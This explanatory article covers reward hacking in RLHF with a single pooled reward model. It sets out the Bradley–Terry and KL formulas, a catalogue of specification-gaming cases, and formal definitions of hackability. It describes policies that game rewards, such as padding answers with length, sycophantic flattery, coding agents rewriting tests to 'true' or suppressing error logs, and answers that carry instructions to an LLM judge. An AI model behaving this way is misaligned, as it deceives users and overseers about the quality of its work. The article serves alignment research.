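# Reward hacking and over-optimisation when training relies on one pooled reward model

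## How is one pooled reward model built, and how is a language model trained against it?

A reward model is a neural network that scores each response to a prompt with a single number. Human annotators compare a limited set of responses, and developers train the reward model to predict their choices by giving higher scores to the responses they prefer. Developers then train the language model against these scores, which stand in for human judgement on far more responses than anyone could read. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It ordinarily uses one pooled reward model, meaning that developers fit a single network to all the annotators' judgements without accounting for who made which judgement.

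Training of this kind raises a proxy reward, the reward model's score, because it cannot measure the true reward, which is what the designers want. The two rewards can diverge. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that lowers the true reward. Over-optimisation means continuing to train past the point where the true reward stops rising and starts to fall.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early case of over-optimisation. Researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that had learned from human comparisons of summaries. Light training against the reward model produced summaries that people liked better. When the researchers pushed the training much further, the predicted quality stayed high, but people liked the summaries less. The most heavily trained version wrote barely coherent English. Its summary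 of a post by someone wondering about gymnastics at 28 began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and its summaries of unrelated posts used the same odd phrasing. The reward model rated this text highly, presumably because the annotators' comparisons had contained almost nothing like it.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers start with a language model that has already been trained on a large body of text and then, usually, on example answers written by people. They collect prompts, sample two or more responses to each, and ask annotators which response is better. They ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). That paper's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models.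 Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, since political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one then go into the training data.

Turning such choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, on which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

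$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to that prompt, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses score 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scored response about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

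Developers then adjust the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

$N$ is the number of comparisons, $x_i$ is the prompt in comparison $i$, $y_i^{+}$ is the response the annotator chose, and $y_i^{-}$ is the one the annotator rejected. If the two responses score 2 and 1, the comparison adds 0.31 to the sum when the annotator chose the higher-scored response and 1.31 when the annotator chose the other. Each training step nudges the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, and the change is larger when the network gave the annotator's choice a lower probability.

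The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. Liu and colleagues explain that the original layer predicts the next word, while the new one computes a single number from the network's internal summary of the prompt and response (4,096 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model).

The score has no natural zero. Scores of 102 and 101 imply the same preference as scores of 2 and 1, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the data contain no direct evidence on whether a poem scored 3 is better than a piece of code scored 2. The summarisation researchers set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

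### Training the policy against the score

The language model being trained is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that reinforcement learning needs too many trials for people to give feedback on each one, but a reward model can score them all.

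The standard objective is the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r_\theta(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. $D$ is the collection of training prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the policy's probability distribution over responses to prompt $x$. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which training has made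 each response more or less likely. It is zero when the two policies are identical. $\beta$ sets how heavily the formula penalises each unit of divergence.

Training runs as a loop. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, the program subtracts the penalty from each score, and a learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring responses somewhat more likely. Early work most often used proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much the policy can change in one step.

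The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues warn that without it, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The summarisation paper similarly says that the penalty keeps outputs near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and adds that it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few stock answers.

The protection this gives depends heavily on $\beta$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution, which real training only approximates. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example of two responses with scores of 2 and 1, the odds of the higher-scored response over the other rise by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about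 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The same happens if the one-point gap is a mistake, so an error that looks minor when developers test the reward model on pairs of responses can dominate the policy they train with it.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This too moves the distribution of answers away from the starting policy, and the distance has a simple formula:

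$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula uses the natural logarithm. A given response wins if the other $n-1$ draws all score below it, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the probability that a single draw from the policy scores below it. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning responses gives the formula, which is exact as long as no two responses tie.

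With $n = 10$ the divergence is 1.4, and with $n = 1{,}000$ it is about 5.9, so a hundred times as much sampling adds only 4.5 units. Because the formula gives the distance without any measurement, researchers often use best-of-n to study how reliable a reward model remains as selection gets stronger. Best-of-n is simpler than reinforcement learning and has fewer settings to get wrong, but it carries the same danger. The response that scores highest out of a thousand may have done so because it is good or because the reward model scored it wrongly.

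### What pooling merges

The pooled score merges the judgements of different people. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared right answer. This is sometimes reasonable. In one comparison from the summarisation project, however, the labellers split four to three, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent such a split only as a small score gap of about 0.29. The gap would be the same whether all seven people were nearly indifferent or they formed two camps with firm, opposite views.

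Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers who fit one model to diverse people are already combining preferences, but in a way that is hard to inspect. The Bradley–Terry loss behaves much like the Borda count, an old voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues ask who gets to judge, by what criteria, and how the judgements are combined. In early work on reward modelling, Leike and colleagues considered only one system and one user, and explicitly left how to trade off different users' preferences outside their paper's scope.

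Pooling also merges criteria, and would do so even with a single annotator. Labellers in the summarisation project had instructions to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post, and whether it was clear, accurate, true to the post's purpose, concise and similar in style, but they gave only one overall verdict. In the South African example, the preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and we can't tell from a single label which of these qualities led the annotator to prefer it. If correct answers in the data also tend to be long and cautious, the reward model may learn to reward length and caution for their own sake. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat this compression of many criteria into one number as central to their explanation of reward hacking.

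Still, developers have good reasons to pool comparisons. They are expensive to collect, and a reward model improves with more of them. The summarisation researchers collected labels in batches and trained each new reward model on all the labels they had so far. They found that doubling the data raised the model's accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. If that trend held for smaller datasets, splitting the same labels among ten separate models would lower each one's accuracy by between three and four points. The training algorithm also needs a single score. With separate scores for accuracy and brevity, somebody has to decide how much accuracy a shorter answer is worth. When annotators give an overall verdict instead, they make that decision themselves, case by case.

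### Where learned reward models still serve

In 2024 Conitzer and colleagues described RLHF as the primary strategy by which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made their pretrained models more capable and controllable. RLHF has since become a smaller part of that training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes its reward from two other kinds now in use. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution, and suit mathematics and code. Rubric-based rewards are used for open-ended tasks. A written rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and a formula combines the judgments into one number.

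Developers now use learned preference models mostly for style, tone and general helpfulness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that preference tuning works well for shaping taste but poorly for correctness, and that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work. Nvidia kept it for the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), as a separate stage after training on verifiable rewards, to improve instruction-following and interaction quality.

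The classic Bradley–Terry reward model is also still in use. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a ready-made one, Skywork-Reward-V2, and adds a length penalty. Its developers call such scores unbounded and noisy, and warn that a higher score does not always mean a better response. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese open-weight model, describes combining fixed rules, learned reward models that output only a score, and generative reward models, which are language models that write out an evaluation. The model's developers find the score-only models efficient and more consistent than the generative ones, but more open to reward hacking.

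Other developers have moved to generative reward models for tasks they cannot check automatically. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's researchers cite evidence that these generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one that compares each response with a fixed reference answer. Both teams still trained their reward models on pooled preference data, Nvidia's partly from a public collection of votes by users of a chatbot-comparison site, and both still trained the policy to maximise a single number. DeepSeek moved furthest from the older design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), where it dropped reward models that output only a score and had the policy itself act as judge, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

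Rewards for style can still produce unintended habits in widely used products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the GPT-5 series' increasing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers higher when they mentioned the creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers written without the personality, and some of those answers probably reinforced it, since OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data it had used to fine-tune a later model. OpenAI does not specify whether the reward came from a learned preference model or a rubric. It removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the cause was found.

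## Which failures make up the classic catalogue of reward hacking?

Researchers were collecting cases of reward hacking well before anyone trained chatbots on human preferences. Most of the early cases come from video games, simulated robots and evolved computer programs, where a person wrote the reward as a formula and could later see exactly how it differed from what they wanted. More recent cases involve rewards learned from human comparisons, and the newest involve the automatic tests that developers use to train coding agents.

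### Rewards written by hand

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would still reflect the aim of finishing the race, but the policy learned to circle in a lagoon and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

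In a second case, from robotics, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Rewarding only a finished stack taught the policy nothing, because random movements almost never produced one. The researchers added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as 0.125 for reaching the first brick and 0.25 for lifting it, against 1 for the stack. In one version the policy flipped the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that it did so because the researchers had measured the brick's height from its bottom face, which ends up high when the brick lies upside down. In another version the arm lifted the brick but never stacked it, because stacking meant losing the lifting reward before the stacking reward arrived.

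Researchers call these intermediate payments shaping rewards, and Krakovna and colleagues put the targets in CoastRunners in the same class. Shaping can change which policy is best, but one form of it is safe:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after an action, $\Phi$ measures progress towards the goal, and $\gamma$ is a factor of at most one that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, these rewards add up to zero along any path that returns to its starting situation, so going in circles earns nothing. In CoastRunners, the boat gains points for each target it hits and loses none for turning back. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a tiny board on which a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The boat can earn as much by stepping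 back and forth over one tile as by sailing the whole track.

The largest early collection of these failures comes from evolutionary computing. An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate designs with random changes and keeps the ones that score best on a fitness function, which serves as the reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathers 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. The table lists four of them with the boat and brick examples.

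| Case | Reward | Intention | What the policy or program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race (OpenAI) | Points for hitting targets | Finish the race quickly | Circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets |
| Brick stacking (Popov and colleagues) | Height of the brick, measured at its bottom face | Lift the brick and stack it on another | Flipped the brick over |
| Virtual creatures (Lehman and colleagues) | Average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds | Walk, crawl or slither | Grew tall and rigid, then fell over |
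| Sorting program (Lehman and colleagues) | No numbers out of order in the output | Repair a faulty sorting program | Returned an empty list every time |
| Output matching (Lehman and colleagues) | Small difference from the correct output, stored in files | Produce the correct output | Deleted the files |
| Aircraft braking (Lehman and colleagues) | Low mechanical stress on aircraft, cable and pilot | Stop a landing aircraft quickly and smoothly | Applied a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero |

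Fixing one flaw in a reward can introduce another. Lehman and colleagues describe a researcher who wanted simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better, but when he watched them, he saw no jumping. They had a few large blocks at the top of a long pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

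Most of the repairs eventually worked. Lehman and colleagues report that in the program-repair cases, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour led to properly debugged programs. Popov and colleagues' final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. In both projects, the researchers could see at once from the result that something had gone wrong.

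### Six sources of the problem

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue that these mistakes have general causes and are not just individual designers' poor choices of formula. They list six causes and illustrate several with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

One source of reward hacking is a goal that can be only partly observed. The robot's designers want a clean office, but they can reward only what its cameras show, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn its reward by blocking its cameras. Another source is the system's complexity, since more code contains more bugs and a more capable policy has more ways to reach them. In Super Mario, for example, a particular sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. The aircraft case is another example, as is a simulated robot in Krakovna and colleagues' collection that was supposed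 to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Amodei and colleagues call their third source of reward hacking abstract rewards. A reward may depend on a concept, such as whether someone has achieved a goal, that only a neural network can recognise, and the network can give absurdly high scores to unusual inputs. The fourth is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A designer might notice that a cleaning robot cleans more on days when it uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

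Feedback loops are the fifth source. If a website shows its most popular advertisements in larger type, more people click on them, and an advertisement that was briefly popular can stay dominant permanently. The last source is that every reward is computed by physical hardware, such as a sensor or a chip, and a policy with a wide enough range of actions may be able to alter it. A program that plays a board game could interfere with the sensor that counts the score. The program that deleted its target files did something similar on a small scale.

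The six failures overlap, and Amodei and colleagues treat feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law. Two apply most directly to a pooled reward model, because it is a neural network standing in for an abstract concept and it learns from features that merely tend to accompany good answers in its data. They also propose remedies, including combining several rewards.

### Rewards learned from people

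Learning the reward from human judgement avoids some of these failures, because an annotator who saw the arm flip the brick over would not have approved. But annotators can misjudge what they see, and the reward model can generalise badly from correct judgements. Both problems appeared in early work on learned rewards.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and trained a reward model to predict which clip they preferred. OpenAI's blog post on the same research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. The reward was the predicted approval of people watching through a camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Even a reward model that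 predicted the annotators' choices perfectly would have rewarded this, because the annotators themselves were mistaken. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

A different fault appeared when Christiano and colleagues trained a policy to play the table-tennis game Pong. They fitted the reward model only to comparisons of clips gathered at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. This happened because the early clips covered only part of what the policy later did. Annotator error was not a factor, since a program generated the comparisons from the game's true score. Christiano and colleagues concluded that developers need to keep collecting feedback as the policy changes.

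The over-optimised summaries about the gymnast are the language-model version of this failure. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that higher scores eventually went with worse summaries. Using a formula instead of the learned reward would not have helped. When the researchers optimised ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the learned reward.

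### Length

Length is the best-measured hack of a learned reward. In one summarisation study, people made small edits that improved summaries, and researchers checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the edited versions 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, those rates fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people.

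Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the benefit of RLHF comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences. Responses became longer on all three. To separate length from everything else, the researchers sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared scores before and after training within each group:

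$$\text{share not due to length} = \frac{1}{\Delta R}\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the overall rise in the average score, $n_b$ is the number of responses in length group $b$, $N$ is the total number of responses, and $\bar r_b$ is the average score in group $b$. If training only made responses longer, the average score within each group would stay the same, so the share would be zero.

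They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on response length. The reward was highest at a chosen target length and fell the further a response was from it. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, then compared each trained policy with the model it had started from.

| Dataset | Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
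|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

In these comparisons, the learned reward models beat the length formula only on WebGPT, by two points. The 2% figure is less reliable because few WebGPT responses before training were as long as those after it, which left little to compare within each group. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. Stack's figure may be higher because its responses were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to get longer.

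Some of the extra length may be informative rather than padding, and simulated annotators may favour long answers themselves. Training on the length formula also changed more than length. On WebGPT it produced responses that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight responses from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler and so pushed the policy towards more descriptive text.

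Some of the growth in length seems to have been worthless, though. Standardising the reward scores during training cut the average WebGPT response from 230 tokens to 128, yet simulated annotators still preferred the shorter responses to the standard version's 49% of the time. The roughly hundred extra tokens had raised the reward without making the answers noticeably more popular. On Stack and RLCD, the same change shortened responses much less but lowered quality somewhat, with win rates of 46% and 41% against the standard version.

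Singhal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.72. Balancing the training data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. This suggests the model had relied mostly on length. Another intervention halved the correlation with no loss of accuracy. Length penalties remain in use, for example in the Rufus-Air recipe.

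### Flattery

Flattery, usually called sycophancy, arises in much the same way. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that affirm their views, so a reward model trained on those ratings learns to reward agreement, and the policy learns to agree. Wang and colleagues distinguish a shallow form, in which the model adds phrases such as "you're right that", from a deeper one, in which it argues for the user's belief and leaves out the evidence against it. Simple penalties can remove the shallow form but not the deeper one.

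The survey also describes Beacon, a benchmark that makes a model choose between a truthful answer and a flattering one. Across twelve leading models, the larger ones were more sycophantic. The suggested reason is that they were better at inferring what the user believed, not that they knew less. If that is right, greater ability alone will not cure the problem. Sycophancy has also appeared in a widely used product, GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update because it had made the model too flattering.

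Flattery is harder to measure than length. A program can count tokens, but detecting flattery requires knowing both what the user believes and what is true. Flattery is also harder for annotators to correct, because those who share the user's mistaken belief may think the flattering answer is better. A more accurate model of the annotators would reproduce this error, so flattery is more like the robot hand than the Pong rallies.

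### Tests and graders

Many current policies get their reward from an automatic check or from another language model acting as judge, which has added new failures to the catalogue. Wang and colleagues list coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass, for instance by changing a test's condition to "true", or that suppress the error logs that would reveal a failure. The sorting program that returned an empty list is a clear precursor. It passed because the test checked that no number was out of order but not that the list contained any numbers. A coding agent with permission to edit files can also change the test itself.

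If the reward for solving a mathematical problem depends only on the final answer, a policy that guesses correctly and then writes a plausible justification earns as much as one that reasons soundly. Wang and colleagues also report that models rewarded for accurate and consistent reasoning may repeat thoughts and correct themselves needlessly, which looks like careful work. When a language model is the judge, a policy can learn to use formatting that the judge tends to favour, or can put instructions to the judge in its answer.

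These failures are weak evidence against pooling in particular, because they exploit a test or a grader, which need not be a learned reward model, let alone one that pools many people's preferences. Better modelling of human preferences would not stop a coding agent from editing a test file. The failures do show that replacing a learned reward with a check on correctness changes which hacks are possible but does not eliminate hacking.

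### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. This excludes gaming, in which the policy leaves that process alone and exploits what it happens to reward. A coding agent tampers if it changes a test's condition to "true", but games the reward if it finds an answer that a bad test accepts. The CoastRunners boat also gamed its reward, because the game kept counting points as its makers had written it to.

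Tampering can affect either the reward function or the information that reaches it. Changes to the function include altering its code, its output or the feedback that trains it. "AI Safety Gridworlds" gives an example of tampering with the information. A policy waters tomato plants, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and earns reward for the number that look watered. If it steps into a bucket, every plant looks watered. The reward function still works correctly, but it receives false information. The paper classes both this example and its boat race as "reward gaming", so the terms are not used consistently across papers.

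Gaming and tampering need different remedies. A designer can fix gaming by writing or learning a better reward. Even a perfect reward function doesn't protect against tampering if the policy can rewrite the function or control its inputs, so the designer has to block that access or remove the policy's incentive to interfere. According to Everitt and colleagues, a policy has this incentive when it can interfere and doing so would raise the reward it observes. They wrote in 2021 that most systems still lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but a coding agent that can edit its own tests has some of that ability.

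A chatbot that only writes text during training can game its reward model but has no direct way to alter it. It may still influence the people whose later judgements are used to retrain the reward model, which makes it hard to separate gaming the model from altering it. The robot hand controlled what the annotators could see without touching the reward model. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users. It could raise its reward by giving them better directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

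Most failures of a pooled reward model are cases of gaming. Long answers, flattery and the garbled summaries all received high scores from a reward model that was scoring outputs as it had learned to in training.

### What a list of cases can show

A single case is enough to prove that a sensible-looking reward can fail, but the catalogue also shows how varied the failures are. They occur in evolution and reinforcement learning, with rewards written as formulas and rewards learned from data, and in tasks from sorting numbers to summarising posts. Amodei and colleagues took this variety as a sign of a deep and general problem, and it is evidence against blaming the failures on a few careless designers.

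We cannot tell from the catalogue how often reward hacking occurs. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Krakovna and colleagues say that such behaviour is common and that they have gathered around 60 examples, but the number of systems those examples were drawn from is unknown.

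The catalogue may make reward hacking look more or less common than it is. People submit striking stories, which makes it look more frequent and more absurd. But Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat these surprises as bugs, fix them and never publish them. Popov and colleagues, for example, gave the flipped brick only part of one sentence. Dull failures are especially easy to miss, because an answer that is a hundred tokens too long looks thorough, whereas a boat on fire is obvious on video.

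A rate measured on older systems would not carry over to newer ones either. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong reward, while a poorer one would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. Estimating how much a given system reward hacks requires an experiment that includes a comparison, as in Singhal and colleagues' work on length. Even their estimates of the share of the score gain due to length ranged from about half on one dataset to nearly all on another.

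## What exactly is reward hacking, and why does optimisation produce it?

The failures in the catalogue were recognisable because people could see that the results were wrong. To explain such failures in general, we need a definition of reward hacking that fits any proxy and an account of why searching for high scores so often leads to results that the proxy wrongly scores highly.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare policies by their value $J$, the total reward that a policy earns on average. A pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

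$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one reward and lowers the other. If the set contains no two policies like this, the pair of rewards is unhackable, and no change of policy that improves the proxy can reduce the true reward. The proxy can still give two policies the same score when the designers prefer one of them, as long as it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

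### An example with three policies

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses. A is wrong, B is correct but muddled, and C is correct and clear. Three policies each give a single response every time. The last row of the table adds a mixed policy that gives C 36% of the time and A otherwise.

| Policy | True reward | Coarse proxy | Finer proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
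| Always B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C 36% of the time, A 64% | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.8 |

With only the three fixed policies, neither proxy is hackable. The coarse proxy gives B and C the same score, but no switch between fixed policies raises its score and lowers the true reward. The finer proxy ranks all three correctly.

The mixed policy, however, has a slightly higher true reward than always giving B, while both proxies score it lower. Switching from the mixed policy to B therefore raises the score on either proxy and lowers the true reward. A developer who tested the finer proxy on pairs of responses would find no mistakes, but the proxy would still be hackable because it overstates how much B is worth relative to C. Language models are mixed policies because they sample their words and can give many different responses to the same prompt.

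### The theorem and its exceptions

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if at least one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy in the set the same value, or if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the exception for a constant reward, but the theorem also includes the exception for equivalent rewards.

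A stationary policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state. The set of all such policies contains an open set, so a proxy over them is safe in this sense only if it is useless or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

The result is so strong because value is linear. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards for individual actions:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

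Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes that action in that state, with later occasions counting for less. For a chatbot that answers one prompt, $F^{\pi}$ is the probability of each response. With three possible responses, every policy is a point in a triangle, and policies with equal reward lie along parallel lines. If the lines for two rewards run in different directions, two of them cross at every point inside the triangle, and moving from that point into a wedge between them raises one reward and lowers the other. This can be avoided only if both sets of lines run in the same direction and both rewards increase towards the same side, which makes the rewards equivalent. In the example, the finer proxy would have had to give C exactly 6 points, because an equivalent proxy can differ from the true reward only by a positive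 scale factor and an added constant.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state. The same reasoning applies when training limits KL divergence from a reference policy, because the policies within that limit also contain an open set. It also applies when an aggregation rule combines several reward models into one score, if that score is itself a reward for each response.

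If the set of policies is finite, however, any true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. The coarse proxy is an example for the three fixed policies. But the proof constructs such a proxy by altering the true reward until two policies tie. Developers who don't know the true reward can't do this, and nothing guarantees that a network trained on comparisons will learn an unhackable proxy.

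Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how easily a safe simplification can become hackable, even for finite sets. The robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that values them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the same proxy is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 points together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

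The theorem's definition of hackability is very strict, so the result is less alarming than it may seem. A tiny loss of true reward is enough to make a pair hackable, even if training would never make the switch that causes it. The finer proxy in the table is hackable, yet the policy that maximises it always gives C, the best response. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In their view, learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, so developers should use them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then check the policy before release.

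### A definition that starts from a plausible proxy

If almost every proxy is hackable, calling a proxy "hackable" does little to distinguish dangerous proxies from usable ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a narrower definition based on a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, which is why a designer would have trusted it. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

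Suppose the reference policy in the example gives A, B and C equally often. The coarse proxy looks reasonable because its correlation with the true reward is about 0.76. Training could produce a policy that always gives B, which raises the proxy from 1.33 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 1.33 to 1. This is reward hacking by this definition. Training could equally well produce a policy that always gives C, which is a success because it gets the same proxy score and raises the true reward to 3.

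The narrower definition also has a drawback, because it excludes some cases of over-optimisation. If a policy's true reward climbs from 1 to 5 and then drops to 2, the policy has been over-optimised, and its developers would have done better to stop earlier. But it hasn't hacked its reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because its true reward is still higher than at the start.

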